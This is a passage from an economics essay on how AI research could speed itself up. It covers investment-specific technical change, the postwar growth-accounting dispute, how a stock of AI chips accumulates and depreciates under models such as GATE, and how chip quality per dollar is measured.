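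Another problem is that a count of researchers treats a better AI model as a larger number of equal workers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises models in the Jones tradition for measuring research in a single unit of efficiency, which makes more AI researchers indistinguishable from more capable ones. The paper cites work by Cunningham and Shetty that compares research to picking apples, where AI can reach only up to a certain height. Adding pickers of the same height clears the lower branches sooner, but taller pickers are needed to reach the higher ones.

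A small gain in ability might be worth a great many additional researchers, which would make r higher than the estimates suggest. But progress has plausibly been much slower when measured by the models' intelligence instead of their efficiency, and that would make r lower.

Another problem is that the estimates for computer vision and language models concern the compute needed for training, while S refers to inference. Doubling S doubles the number of AI researchers that a given set of chips can run. Better training can produce more capable models, but Ho and Whitfill note that the argument carries over exactly only if the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to training compute, which nobody has established.

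Forethought tried to account for several of these points. Starting from the estimates for computer vision and other software, it raised r by up to a factor of two for improvements beyond better training, such as running models faster, and by perhaps another factor of two for new capabilities. This gave a range of about 1 to 4. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for research with a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had growing amounts of compute for their experiments. These adjustments are informed guesses, and the final range is too wide to tell whether progress would speed up or slow down.

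The value of r can also change, and it must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the physical limit of what a given set of chips can do. Nobody knows how far away that limit is. Forethought argues that it is probably well above human ability, partly because developers will most likely train the first AI systems able to automate research with far more computation than a human brain uses by adulthood. That would leave a lot of room for more efficient learning. Even if r is above 1 today, it could fall below 1 before AI does all the research, though Forethought considers this less likely the sooner full automation arrives.

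## What investment-specific technical change means

An ideas production function can describe research on chips as well as software. But better chips, unlike better algorithms, help only those who buy them. Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997) modeled this kind of progress in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change* to find out how much of postwar American growth came from better equipment of all kinds.

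### The equipment equation

In their model, people can either consume output or invest it in equipment. The stock of equipment follows

equipment next year = (1 − δ) × equipment this year + q × investment.

Machines count toward the stock according to the work they can do. A share δ of the stock wears out each year, and one unit of output buys q units of equipment. With q fixed at 1, this is the ordinary equation for capital.

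Suppose a country has 100 units of equipment, loses 10% of it to wear each year and invests 10 units of output each year. If q is 1, the stock stays at 100. If engineers then raise q to 1.04, the same investment adds 10.4 units of equipment, and next year's stock is 100.4. After ten years the stock is 102.6, and it eventually approaches 104. If the country invested nothing, the engineers' discovery would not affect its stock.

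Robert Solow's 1957 growth accounting described technical progress differently, as Greenwood and Jovanovic explain in *Accounting for Growth* (2001). Solow wrote output as z × F(k, l), where k is capital, l is labour and z is the level of technology. Progress in this model is neutral, meaning that a rise in z makes every machine and every worker more productive at once, and nobody has to buy anything. Solow came to think this unrealistic, because most inventions have to be built into new machines before they are useful. In 1960 he proposed the model from which the equipment equation descends. Software in the formula for AI labour works like z.

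The two kinds of progress have effects of very different size. Greenwood and colleagues used the production function

output = z × equipment^0.17 × structures^0.13 × labour^0.70,

in which structures are buildings and the like, which do not benefit from q. If z rises by 4%, output rises by 4% immediately. In the long run it rises by 5.8%, because a country that invests a fixed share of a larger output also ends up with more equipment and structures. If q rises by 4%, output in the invented country rises by about 0.07% in the first year, and by only 1.0% in the long run.

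The equation also determines how to add up machines of different ages. Each purchase enters the stock at the q of its own year and then wears out. If q grows by 4% a year and equipment wears out at 12.4% a year, the rate that Greenwood and Jovanovic take from the American national accounts, then a dollar spent on equipment ten years ago provides 18% as much capacity today as a dollar spent now. Wear alone would leave 27%, but the older dollar also bought less equipment.

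### Relative price as a measure of technology

Economists can't observe q directly, but they can infer it from prices. If a unit of output can be turned into q units of equipment, and equipment makers compete, then a unit of equipment costs 1/q units of output. *The new view of growth and business cycles*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, gives the example of a machine that makes a given number of bicycles, which would have cost fewer restaurant meals in 1998 than in 1958.

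The machine in this comparison has to do the same work in both years. If a new computer costs as much as last year's model and does twice as much work, the price of computing has halved. The economist Robert Gordon published equipment prices adjusted for such improvements in 1990, and Greenwood and colleagues used his series, which ended in 1983. According to Oulton (2004), in *Investment-specific technological change and growth accounting*, they extended it to 1990 by subtracting about 1.5 percentage points a year from the growth of the official price index.

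The growth rate of q varies somewhat by period. *1974* (Greenwood and Yorukoglu, 1997) found that the relative price of equipment fell by about 3.3% a year before 1974 and 4% a year afterwards, and connected the faster decline with the spread of information technology. *Investment-Specific Technical Change in the US (1947–2000)* (Cummins and Violante, 2002) covered 24 types of equipment and software and estimated that quality improved by 4% a year overall and by more than 6% a year in the 1990s. These estimates extrapolate Gordon's adjustments, so they don't independently confirm the earlier results.

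Prices can also move for reasons unrelated to technology. Oulton gives the example of an economy where making equipment takes more capital and less labour than making consumer goods. If wages rise relative to the cost of capital, equipment becomes relatively cheaper even though both industries improve at the same rate. Also, if equipment makers gain market power and raise their profit margins, q appears to grow more slowly than it does.

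Still, some evidence supports reading the price as a sign of technology. Equipment prices tend to fall fastest when investment is booming, according to the Chicago article. Demand alone can't easily explain this, since a surge of buyers would normally push prices up. Samaniego and Sun (2020), in *The relative price of capital and economic structure*, found that the trend in the price of capital varies a lot between countries. Their model, in which productivity grows at different rates across many industries, accounts for this variation mainly through differences in the mix of capital goods that countries use. A single national q is therefore an average over machines that improve at very different rates, and it would be a poor guide to any one of them.

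The largest doubt is probably about the quality adjustments. Gordon's work suggests that official statistics miss many improvements in equipment. But Whelan (2000), in *Balanced Growth Revisited*, points out that the statistics may also miss improvements elsewhere, such as in financial services, where statisticians make few adjustments for quality. Because q is measured from a relative price, correcting only the equipment prices exaggerates its growth if consumer services have also improved more than the statistics show.

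### The yearly cost of holding a machine

A falling price is good for buyers of new machines and bad for anyone who already owns one. Suppose a firm buys a machine for $1,000, uses it for a year and then sells it. If the interest rate is 6%, the firm gives up $60 that it could have earned on the money. The machine loses 12.4% of its capacity to wear. Meanwhile the price of new equipment falls by 4%, so whatever capacity remains is worth 4% less. The firm sells the machine for

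$1,000 × 0.876 × 0.96 = $841.

Its total cost for the year is $219, made up of $60 in interest and $159 in lost value. In general, the yearly cost per dollar of price is very nearly

interest rate + rate of wear + rate of price decline.

Here the sum is 22.4 cents. The exact figure is half a cent lower because the price decline applies only to the part of the machine that has not worn out. This correction vanishes over very short periods, and Greenwood and Jovanovic derive the simple sum as an exact condition in continuous time. Firms keep buying equipment until the last dollar they spend yields just enough each year to cover the three costs.

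For most equipment, wear costs more than interest or the fall in the machine's price. Computing is an exception because its price falls so fast. Greenwood and Jovanovic cite estimates that the cost of a given amount of computer processing fell by between 27% and 50% a year from 1950 to 1980. If the price falls by 27% and interest and wear stay the same, the firm's cost for the year is $421, nearly twice the earlier figure, so the buyer has to earn the money back quickly.

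### Wear and obsolescence

The second and third terms of the formula both reduce the machine's resale price, but only wear reduces how much work it can do. Obsolescence lowers the price because better or cheaper new machines are available, even when the old machine works as well as it did when new.

This affects how one measures the stock. An analyst who looks only at second-hand prices would see the $1,000 machine lose 15.9% of its value in a year and might use that figure as δ in the equipment equation. If buyers install 100 new units of capacity every year, the stock then appears to settle at 629 units. With the correct rate, wear of 12.4%, it settles at 806. The 15.9% rate is right for the stock's value in terms of consumer goods, but not for a stock counted in capacity.

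In the basic model, obsolescence never leads an owner to scrap a machine, because the economy can always use less labour on each old machine. But real machines often need a fixed crew or a fixed amount of floor space or electricity. For example, a machine might do work worth $300 in its first year and cost $200 a year to run. If the value of its work falls by 4% a year as cheaper machines come into use, the owner should scrap it after about ten years, even if it has not worn at all. Greenwood and Jovanovic note that obsolescence also leads to scrapping in Kenneth Arrow's 1962 growth model, because each machine needs a set number of workers.

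Until that point it usually pays to keep the old machine, which the owner has already paid for. Greenwood and Jovanovic reproduce figures on American blast furnaces that show how long this can delay progress. In 1911 the best plants produced 0.313 tons of pig iron per hour of work, and the industry average was 0.140. By 1926 the best plants produced 0.573 tons, but the average, at 0.296, was still slightly below the best plants' 1911 rate.

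### Sixty per cent of postwar growth

To turn the growth of q into a share of American growth, Greenwood and colleagues considered a balanced growth path. On it, the production function above gives

growth of output per hour = (growth of z + 0.17 × growth of q) / 0.70.

The calculation includes 0.17 because q affects output only through equipment. Dividing by 0.70 adds the growth that follows when a richer economy invests more.

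According to Oulton's account of Greenwood and colleagues' figures, q grew by 3.21% a year between 1954 and 1990. They calculated the growth of z as a residual, what was left after subtracting the contributions of equipment, structures and labour, and got 0.39% a year. Together these rates imply that output per hour grew by 1.34% a year. If better equipment had been the only source of progress, it would have grown by 0.78% a year, or 58% of the total, which Greenwood and Yorukoglu round to 60%. Greenwood and Jovanovic repeated the exercise for 1948 to 1992 and attributed 63% of growth to better equipment and 35% to neutral progress.

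Although q grew about eight times as fast as z, it contributed only 1.4 times as much. The result therefore depends heavily on the exponent of 0.17 as well as on Gordon's prices.

American productivity growth slowed sharply after 1973, just as equipment began to improve faster. This well-known slowdown is even more puzzling if the stock of equipment was growing faster than the official figures showed, because the residual z must then have done even worse than economists had thought. Greenwood and Jovanovic regard this as a failure of the basic model and suggest that firms needed time to adopt the new machines and learn to use them. In their simulation, the growth of q rises from 3.5% to 5% a year, and labour productivity falls below its old trend for about thirty years. Without the learning costs, it recovers ten years sooner. They assumed the shape of the adoption curve, so the thirty years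 should be taken as an illustration. Still, it seems plausible that q measures what new equipment could do for experienced users, which may be much more than its first buyers get out of it.

### The growth-accounting dispute

Not all economists accepted the 60%. The disagreement began with how to measure output. Greenwood and colleagues measured all output in units of consumer goods:

consumption + investment in equipment + investment in structures = output.

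Charles Hulten used a similar model in 1992, but multiplied investment in equipment by q, so that better machines counted as more output in the year they were made. National accounts do much the same when they divide spending on equipment by an equipment price index. Greenwood and colleagues argued that this conventional method, which they associated with Dale Jorgenson, is mistaken and understates the role of new equipment.

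Oulton, whose critique appeared in the *Journal of Monetary Economics* in 2007, replied that the two approaches are compatible. Imagine an economy with two industries, one making consumer goods and the other equipment. Both combine capital and labour in the same way, but their productivity, A_c and A_e, can grow at different rates. If both industries are competitive, the relative price of equipment is A_c / A_e, and therefore

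growth of q = growth of A_e − growth of A_c.

Neutral progress is the growth of A_c. The 3.21% annual growth in q is the difference between productivity growth of 3.60% among equipment makers and 0.39% in the rest of the economy, so q measures the productivity of equipment makers relative to everyone else. If productivity grew by 3% a year in both, machines would get better every year but q would not change.

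Whelan built a two-industry model of this kind and found that it fits American data better than a one-industry model does. From 1992 to 1999, real investment grew 4.7 percentage points a year faster than real consumption. But the ratio of investment spending to consumption spending showed no trend over the postwar period, because falling prices offset the growing quantities. A one-industry model has only one price, so it cannot produce both patterns.

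Oulton then compared the figures of Greenwood and colleagues with a growth-accounting study by Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, which used official prices and covered 1958 to 1996. Based on the official prices, q grew by only 1.23% a year. Oulton used each set of data to calculate the share due to investment-specific progress for two questions.

| | Data of Greenwood and colleagues | Data of Jorgenson and Stiroh |
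|---|---|---|
| Share of long-run growth in consumption per hour | 58% | 37% |
| Share of aggregate productivity growth | 38% | 26% |

The first row includes the additional capital that people accumulate because equipment has become cheaper. The second leaves it out and weights q by the share of output that goes into new equipment, which was 7.3% in the data of Greenwood and colleagues, instead of by 0.17. Oulton concluded that more of the disagreement comes from the data than from the method. In these figures the two matter about equally, since switching to official prices lowers the 58% by 21 points and moving to the second row lowers it by 20.

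Both questions are valid. The first row gives the growth that would eventually be lost if equipment stopped improving relative to other goods, and the second gives how much of measured productivity growth came from that relative improvement. Oulton also grants that there is a case for measuring everything in consumer goods when measuring welfare, as long as depreciation is subtracted first. The dispute affects the claim that better equipment accounts for most of postwar growth, which holds only with Gordon's prices and the first question. It does not affect the equipment equation or the holding-cost formula.

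Greenwood and Jovanovic also showed that if an analyst ignores q and adds up past spending on equipment without adjusting for quality, the missing progress appears in the residual. If capital has an exponent of 0.3 and q grows by 4% a year, the analyst will find 1.2% a year of neutral progress in an economy that has none. The same error would be larger for AI. Compute has an exponent of 1 in the formula for AI labour, so on a steady path, an analyst who measured chips by the dollars spent on them would credit software with the entire improvement in chips.

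### Where better equipment comes from

So far q has simply risen by itself. Krusell (1998), in *Investment-Specific R&D and the Decline in the Relative Price of Capital*, made it the product of research. As Greenwood and Jovanovic present the model, a single firm makes each type of equipment, rents it out and hires researchers to raise its q. These researchers build partly on the firm's own designs and partly on the average level of the industry. The firm's profit margin pays for the research. When all firms are alike, the result is

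growth of q = G(h),

where h is the number of researchers at each firm and G rises with h, though by less and less.

Greenwood and Jovanovic see three difficulties with the idea that research drives growth. It implies that growth should have sped up over the decades as the number of researchers rose, but growth has not sped up. It also implies that merging two identical countries would make both grow faster, because each firm could then employ twice as many researchers. Finally, research seems too small to drive so much growth, since officially it takes about 3% of American output and most countries report none.

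The ideas production function from the previous section, with q in place of S, deals with the first two. As long as β is above 0, more researchers do not permanently raise growth, and merging two countries raises the level of q but not its long-run growth rate. The small size of research is less of a problem than it looks, because many countries import machines designed elsewhere, and a design has to be paid for only once, while every user pays to put it to work. Greenwood and Jovanovic cite an estimate that implementing new technology in the United States costs about 20 times as much as research. They suggest applying research-based models to the whole world.

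In 2007, Roberto Samaniego also modelled q as the result of research. Davidson and colleagues treat chip quality the same way in their model of AI, using an ideas production function of the same form as the one for software.

Production experience is another possible explanation. In Arrow's model, equipment makers improve by producing, so q depends on how much equipment they have made so far. Greenwood and Jovanovic think this may well be why information technology became cheaper so quickly. Many industries use it, so its makers gained experience much faster than makers of specialized equipment such as coal-mining machinery. A price series alone cannot separate the two explanations, but they have different implications for AI. Additional AI researchers could raise q directly if it depends on research, but they would have to wait for factories to produce more chips if it depends on experience.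 To the extent that experience has driven down the cost of chips, a model that attributes all of the decline to research overstates what more researchers can achieve.

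## How the stock of chips grows

Whether research or production experience makes chips better, the improvement has no effect until somebody buys the better chips. Davidson and colleagues express this in one equation for the chip stock:

dK_H/dt = a_H × H × Y − δ_H × K_H.

This equation adapts the equipment equation of Greenwood and colleagues to chips and continuous time. Y is output and a_H is the share of output that goes into chips, so a_H × Y is annual spending on chips. Multiplying by chip quality, H, converts this spending into computing capacity. The last term is the capacity lost to wear, where δ_H is the share of the stock that fails or goes out of service each year.

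The natural unit for chip quality is operations per year per dollar. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a computer model of how AI development and the world economy affect each other, bases its starting value on Nvidia's H100 chip. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second and costs $30,000 to $40,000, so a dollar buys roughly 10^18 operations a year. An economy that spends 0.2% of a $100 trillion output, or $200 billion, on such chips adds 2 × 10^29 operations a year to its stock. Large buyers get less for their money because they also pay for cooling, power supply and fast connections between the chips.

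The equation measures chips by their total computing capacity, not their number. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs (Google's AI chips) rose by about 65% to roughly 800,000, but their total computing capacity doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. How much of that doubling came from a rise in H depends on what the newer chips cost.

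In the equation for the stock, chip quality appears only in the term for new purchases. Software enters separately, as a factor S that multiplies the whole stock to give AI labour. A chip therefore keeps its original capacity until it fails, but it can run the newest software.

Davidson and colleagues put software improvement at 110% a year, chip quality growth at 37%, and wear at 20% of the stock, all continuously compounded. At these rates, a batch of chips loses 45% of its capacity to wear in three years, but better software lets the remaining chips do about 15 times as much work as the full batch did when new. The same money spent on new chips after three years would buy about 5.5 times the capacity that the old batch has left. These figures probably overstate the old chips' output a little, since some new methods need more memory than old chips have.

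### Adding up past purchases

The equation says how the stock changes at each moment. To find the stock itself, one adds up all the capacity that buyers have ever installed and subtracts what has worn out since:

K_H = sum over all past purchases of (a_H × H × Y at the time of purchase) × e^(−δ_H × age).

Suppose that the investment share stays constant, while H and Y each grow at a constant rate. Purchases then grow at the sum of the two rates. A year later, for every batch in the sum there is a new batch of the same age that is larger by the same factor, so the whole stock has grown by that factor too. On the balanced growth path, therefore,

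growth of K_H = growth of H + growth of Y.

If output grows by about 3% a year, Davidson and colleagues' rates imply that the stock of chips grows at a continuous rate of 40% a year, which multiplies it by 1.49 each year. When the stock is 100 units, buyers must be adding capacity at a rate of 60 units a year, 20 to replace wear and 40 for growth.

The investment share and the rate of wear affect only the size of the stock, which on this path is

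K_H = a_H × H × Y / (growth of K_H + δ_H).

An economy that permanently doubles its chip spending ends up with twice the stock it would otherwise have had, but the stock's growth rate returns to 40% a year. If wear were 30% instead of 20%, the stock would be 14% smaller but would still grow by 40% a year.

On this path, an extra percentage point of growth in either chip quality or software adds one percentage point to the growth of AI labour, but the two differ in how soon a change takes effect.

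### How long a better chip takes to matter

Because purchases make up 60% of the stock per year in this example, the share of the stock that is less than x years old is

1 − e^(−0.6x).

Chips bought in the past year make up 45% of the stock, and those bought in the past two years make up 70%. Suppose that engineers find a way to get 10% more computing for every dollar, and that chip quality then grows at its usual 37% from the higher level. Every later purchase adds 10% more computing than it would have. The stock is therefore 4.5% larger than it would have been after one year, 7% larger after two, and 9.5% larger after five. If programmers instead find a way to get 10% more work out of every chip, AI labour rises by 10% as soon as the owners install the new software.

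The length of the delay depends on how fast chips wear out and how fast purchases grow. If chip quality did not normally grow, purchases would rise by only 3% a year, in line with output. About 21% of the stock would then be less than a year old, and the same 10% improvement would raise the stock by 2.1% after one year and 3.7% after two. It would take three years to get half the benefit, compared with 14 months in the main example. Rapid progress in chips therefore shortens the wait for any one improvement, because each year's purchases are so much larger than the last that old chips soon make up only a small part of the stock.

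Actual purchases have recently grown faster than in either case. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a continuous rate of 92%. The table shows how old the stock would eventually be at each growth rate, assuming wear of 20%.

| Age of capacity | Purchases grow 3% a year | Purchases grow 40% a year | Purchases grow 92% a year |
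|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 21% | 45% | 67% |
| 1 to 2 years | 16% | 25% | 22% |
| 2 to 3 years | 13% | 14% | 7% |
| More than 3 years | 50% | 17% | 4% |

The last column can be roughly checked against a separate estimate from Epoch AI, that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. With 20% wear, about 73% of the capacity in place at the end of the year was less than a year old, so 45% is too low for the present boom. At the 2025 pace, an improvement in chips would deliver half its benefit in seven or eight months.

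A lasting change in the pace of chip progress also takes time to affect the stock's growth fully. If the growth of chip quality rose permanently from 37% to 47% a year, the growth of the stock would rise from 40% to about 45% after one year and 47% after two, eventually approaching 50%. This delay hardly matters for a ten-year forecast, but it matters a good deal for one in which research speeds up sharply within a year or two, because software gains would arrive in full before enough new chips had been bought to deliver most of the chip gains.

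If an economy stopped buying chips entirely, its stock would shrink by 18% in a year, but AI labour would keep growing as long as software improved faster than the chips wore out.

### GATE and the cost of expanding quickly

*GATE* contains the same asymmetry between software and chips. It tracks effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency and covers both training and inference. In the notation used for AI labour, and writing E for effective compute, its rule is

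dE/dt = (growth of S) × E − δ_H × E + (new capacity) × S.

Software growth multiplies all existing effective compute, whereas chip quality affects only new capacity. With 100 units of effective compute, S at 1 and the rates of the main example, the three terms are 110, −20 and 60. They add up to 150, so effective compute grows by 150% a year, with 110% from software and 40% from chips.

In the equation of Davidson and colleagues, buyers can expand the stock as fast as they like at an unchanged price. GATE adds adjustment costs, which are the extra costs of expanding quickly when factories, specialised machines and materials are in short supply. If x is the capacity that buyers add in a year as a share of the existing stock, the default settings multiply the bill by

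[(1 + 2x)^4 − 1] / 8x.

Buyers who only replace the 20% of their stock lost to wear each year pay 1.8 times the basic price of chips. At the main example's rate of 60%, they pay 4.7 times the basic price, and if the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, they pay about 12 times. The extra cost is much lower for ordinary capital. A buyer who spends as much in a year as the existing stock is worth gets 73% of that sum in new capital if the money goes into ordinary capital, but only 37% if it goes into chips.

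The 2 in this formula is the number of years it takes to expand chip supply without severe extra costs. It comes from data on 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which took between 1.6 and 2.2 years to go from construction to production, depending on the region. The exponent of 4 is a judgement, based only on the argument that chip supply is much harder to expand than ordinary capital, for which GATE uses an exponent of 2. GATE's range for chips is 3 to 5.

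I would treat the multiples of 4.7 and 12 as too high.

GATE derives its chip quality from the market price of the H100 during a shortage, so that price presumably already includes part of the premium that the formula adds.

The costs also lengthen the delay. In the main example, with GATE's cost formula and unchanged spending, a 10% gain in chip quality raises the stock by about 2.3% after one year and 4.1% after two, roughly half as much as without the costs. GATE measures the speed of expansion in computing capacity, so buying better chips counts as faster expansion and costs more. This seems too strict, because a factory that switches to a better design can produce more computing without new buildings, though it may need new machines. The true first-year figure is probably between 2.3% and 4.5%.

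GATE assumes that chips wear out at a rate of 30% a year, based on Titan, an American supercomputer with 18,688 graphics chips that ran from 2012 to 2019. Titan's chips lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, which implies a rate of 36%. But the replacements that operators installed in 2017 lasted longer, so the first batch may have been unusually poor. One machine from the last decade is weak evidence for today's data centres, and the 20% rate that Davidson and colleagues use is just as plausible.

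### Research and physical limits in GATE

In GATE, research improves chip quality through an ideas production function like the one for software, except that the input is money. The model starts with $100 billion a year of spending on chip research and a growth rate of 27.5%, lower than the 37% of Davidson and colleagues. Doubling the spending raises that rate only to about 30%, because the exponent on spending is 0.14. This exponent is the estimate of 0.4 for the chess engine Stockfish multiplied by 0.35, because research increases less than proportionally with spending. A chess engine is weak evidence about chip design, and GATE allows exponents from 0.0625 to 1, so doubling the budget could raise the growth rate by anywhere from 4% to 100%.

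In these settings, ideas for better chips become harder to find, but only slowly. If research spending stays constant, a tenfold improvement in chip quality lowers the growth rate of chip quality by 16%.

GATE also caps chip quality at 100,000 times its starting level. The growth rate of quality falls in proportion to the remaining distance to the cap, measured in logarithms, so it has halved by the time chips are about 300 times better. If the underlying rate were 37% a year, reaching that point would take about 22 years. The balanced path of the main example can therefore last for decades but not forever. Once chip quality stops improving, the stock of chips can grow only as fast as output if the investment share is constant.

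Computing produces heat, which sets a second ceiling. GATE caps usable compute at 2 × 10^38 operations a year, assuming chips can use at most 1% of the energy the Earth receives and gives off. The starting stock is around 10^28, so at 40% growth the cap is nearly 60 years away.

### How fast the stock returns to its path

*The macroeconomics of AI capacity* (Rice, 2026) models an economy with two kinds of capital, AI capacity and conventional capital. AI capacity raises productivity and also produces digital services at low cost. When the model is calibrated to advanced economies, AI capacity has a half-life of about seven quarters, while conventional capital takes roughly a decade to adjust.

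This half-life is the time in which half of any gap between the stock and its long-run level disappears, not the lifetime of a chip. If a supply failure left the stock 10% too small, it would be about 5% too small after 21 months and 2.5% too small after 42. The comparable figure is 14 months in the main example and three years in the version without growth in chip quality. Rice's result is between them, which mildly supports the order of magnitude, but the models are too different for the comparison to test either set of rates.

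Rice says AI capacity needs high replacement investment because of rapid economic obsolescence. If the stock is measured by capacity, a rate of decline that includes obsolescence would be too high, as it would be for other equipment. The exception is when owners switch off working chips, for instance to free electricity for better ones.

Short-lived hardware also makes investment volatile. Rice finds that modest changes in gross spending can produce large swings in measured AI investment while the stock itself moves little. This can happen when investment is measured net of replacement. If a stock of 100 units loses 20 a year and buyers install 24, it grows by 4. If they cut their purchases by 10%, to 21.6 units, net investment falls by 60%, to 1.6. But the stock ends the year at 101.6 instead of 104, a difference of just over 2%, so the fall in investment is a poor guide to how much computing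 the economy has lost. With wear of 6.5%, GATE's figure for ordinary capital, and the same initial growth of 4 units, a 10% cut in purchases would reduce net investment by only 26%.

In Rice's model, making chips durable enough to lower depreciation by two percentage points a quarter benefits people as much as a 0.36% rise in consumption, and a compute tax of the same size reduces the long-run AI stock by about a fifth. In the main example, cutting yearly depreciation from 20% to 12% would raise the stock by 15% at unchanged spending. None of these changes would alter the stock's long-run growth rate in Davidson and colleagues' equation.

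### When the investment share rises

So far the investment share has been constant. If it changes, its growth adds to the growth of purchases:

growth of purchases = growth of a_H + growth of H + growth of Y.

Purchases have been growing at a continuous rate of 92% a year. If chip quality accounts for 37 points of this and output for 3, the remaining 52 points, more than half the total, come from buyers spending a larger share of output on chips. That share would have grown about 1.7-fold a year. The split depends on the 37-point figure for chip quality, but even a considerably higher figure would leave a large contribution from the rising share.

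Spending on compute cannot rise for ever as a share of world output. GATE puts this spending at roughly $200 billion in 2024, based on what the major AI firms spent. That is about 0.2% of GATE's starting figure for world output, $110 trillion. If the share kept growing at 52% a year from there, it would reach 25% in about nine and a half years and 100% in twelve. Well before that, people would have to give up a noticeable part of their consumption or of their other investment.

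When the share levels off, the growth of purchases drops at once from 92% to 40% a year. The stock slows more gradually because it is small relative to the rate of buying. Its growth falls from 92% to about 60% after one year and 50% after two, and then approaches 40%. With continuous compounding, this means the stock goes from growing 2.5-fold a year to growing 1.5-fold, although chips are improving as fast as ever. Anyone who extends the recent growth of compute far into the future is therefore assuming that the share will keep rising.

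GATE lets the share vary. An imaginary planner divides output each year among consumption, chips, chip research, software research and other capital to make people as well off as possible over time. The planner invests more in chips when AI can take over more tasks, and less when rapid expansion is expensive. This is more realistic than a constant share in that investment responds to returns. But the planner coordinates the whole world economy and, in the basic version, knows exactly how much computing each further step of automation will take. An optional version makes the planner uncertain, which according to the paper can reduce or delay investment. The paper also notes that the model leaves out competition between AI companies, which might make firms buy chips earlier than a planner would.

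Davidson and colleagues keep the share constant, but their calibration requires it to be 25% of output, which is plainly unrealistic for the present economy. With world output at $110 trillion, that would be $27.5 trillion a year, nearly 140 times the $200 billion of 2024.

Setting the share of output invested in chips at 25% distorts the growth rates less than one might expect. The share enters the chip equation only in the product a_H × H, so dividing it by 100 and choosing a unit of chip quality that makes H 100 times higher gives exactly the same stock. On the balanced path, growth does not depend on the share at all. The 25% matters more for how far chip investment could still rise. An economy that invests 0.2% of its output in chips can multiply that share many times if AI becomes much more profitable, whereas one that already invests 25% could at most quadruple it, and only by giving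 up everything else.

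## Measuring chip quality, chip spending and obsolescence

Davidson and colleagues' assumption about chip quality is much closer to the data than their 25% investment share. They assume quality grows at a continuous rate of 37% a year, or 45% with annual compounding. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. This is a continuous rate of 40%, with a 90% confidence interval of 31% to 51%, so 37% is well inside the range.

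Epoch AI divides the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, so widely sold chips count for more than better chips that few people buy. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an Nvidia H100. The average across all chips sold was only 2.3 times the H100's, because most of the money went to Nvidia.

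Growth was 6% a year until mid-2024 and then about 100% a year, as buyers moved from the H100 to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. The series is short, so the estimate depends on the method, and using only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year instead of 49%. A longer comparison supports the higher figure. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that began selling in 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance, which over nine years is also growth of 49% a year.

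### Operations, memory and power

Chips can do arithmetic on numbers with more bits, which are more precise, or fewer bits, which are quicker to process. Epoch AI weights each operation by its number of bits, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. Halving the bits usually doubles a chip's speed, and the weighting cancels this out.

Suppose a laboratory that has always trained in 16-bit numbers finds that 8-bit numbers work just as well. It gets twice as much work from chips that support both formats, but the weighted measure doesn't change. If the whole industry made this switch over four years, an unweighted count of operations would grow 17 percentage points a year faster. Some of that gain arguably belongs to software, because researchers had to find training methods that tolerate the lower precision. An analyst can assign that part to either software or chips but should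 count it only once.

Measuring performance in a single number format avoids the problem but leaves out real gains. Epoch AI found that the 16-bit performance of AI hardware has grown by 36% a year, and that new number formats and tensor cores (circuits specialised for AI arithmetic) brought further gains. The 36% rate is per chip, not per dollar. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit performance, although modern training mostly uses shorter formats.

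All these measures rely on the peak speeds in chipmakers' specifications. A chip serving customers often runs below its peak because it has to wait for data from memory. According to Epoch AI, the total memory bandwidth of AI chips, the rate at which they can move data to and from memory, has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2022. Computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, so for work limited by memory, counting only operations understates the growth by about a quarter each year. The connections between chips also matter when a model is too large for one chip. Memory bandwidth and these connections probably help explain why the capacity to run AI agents has grown so much faster than raw computing capacity.

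Epoch AI's price covers only the chip or module, but owners also pay for servers, buildings and power supply. Suppose these other costs equal the cost of the chips. If they stayed the same per unit of computing while chips gave 49% more computing per dollar, a dollar of total spending would buy only 20% more. But newer chips also need less power for the same work, as Rahman reports in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. If the other costs per unit of computing fell in line with power use, a dollar of total spending would buy 44% more. The second figure is probably closer to the truth, since much of a data centre's equipment delivers power and removes heat.

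### Nvidia's margin and other price changes

Suppose a chip costs Nvidia $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000. If a competitor forced the price down to $20,000, performance per dollar would double even though nobody had improved the chip.

The mix of sellers also affects average performance per dollar. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, and Epoch AI values those chips at roughly what the two companies pay their manufacturers. Nvidia's prices include its own, larger margin. If buyers had moved a tenth of their Nvidia spending in late 2025 to the TPU v6e at Google's cost, average performance per dollar would have risen by 13% without any new chip.

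Export controls lowered the average performance per dollar of AI chips. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It accounted for a tenth of spending on AI chips in 2024 and lowered that year's average by 7%. Shortages can also raise prices, as they did for AI chip memory in early 2026.

Whether to remove the margin depends on the equation. The equation for the chip stock should use the price buyers pay, because this determines how much computing their spending buys. The ideas production function describes technology, so production cost is the better measure there. Davidson and colleagues use the same measure of chip quality in both equations, which is accurate only while margins are fairly stable.

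### A quality-adjusted price index

Another way to measure chip quality is hedonic regression, which estimates what buyers pay for each characteristic of a product. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, applied it to newly released AI chips. Their equation has the form

log price = year effect + b₁ × log speed + b₂ × log memory + b₃ × log power.

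Speed is the maximum number of operations per second in any format of at least 8 bits, and power is the most heat the chip is designed to give off. The year effect is the part of the price that these characteristics don't explain. If it falls by 0.1 from one year to the next, a chip with the same characteristics costs about 10% less.

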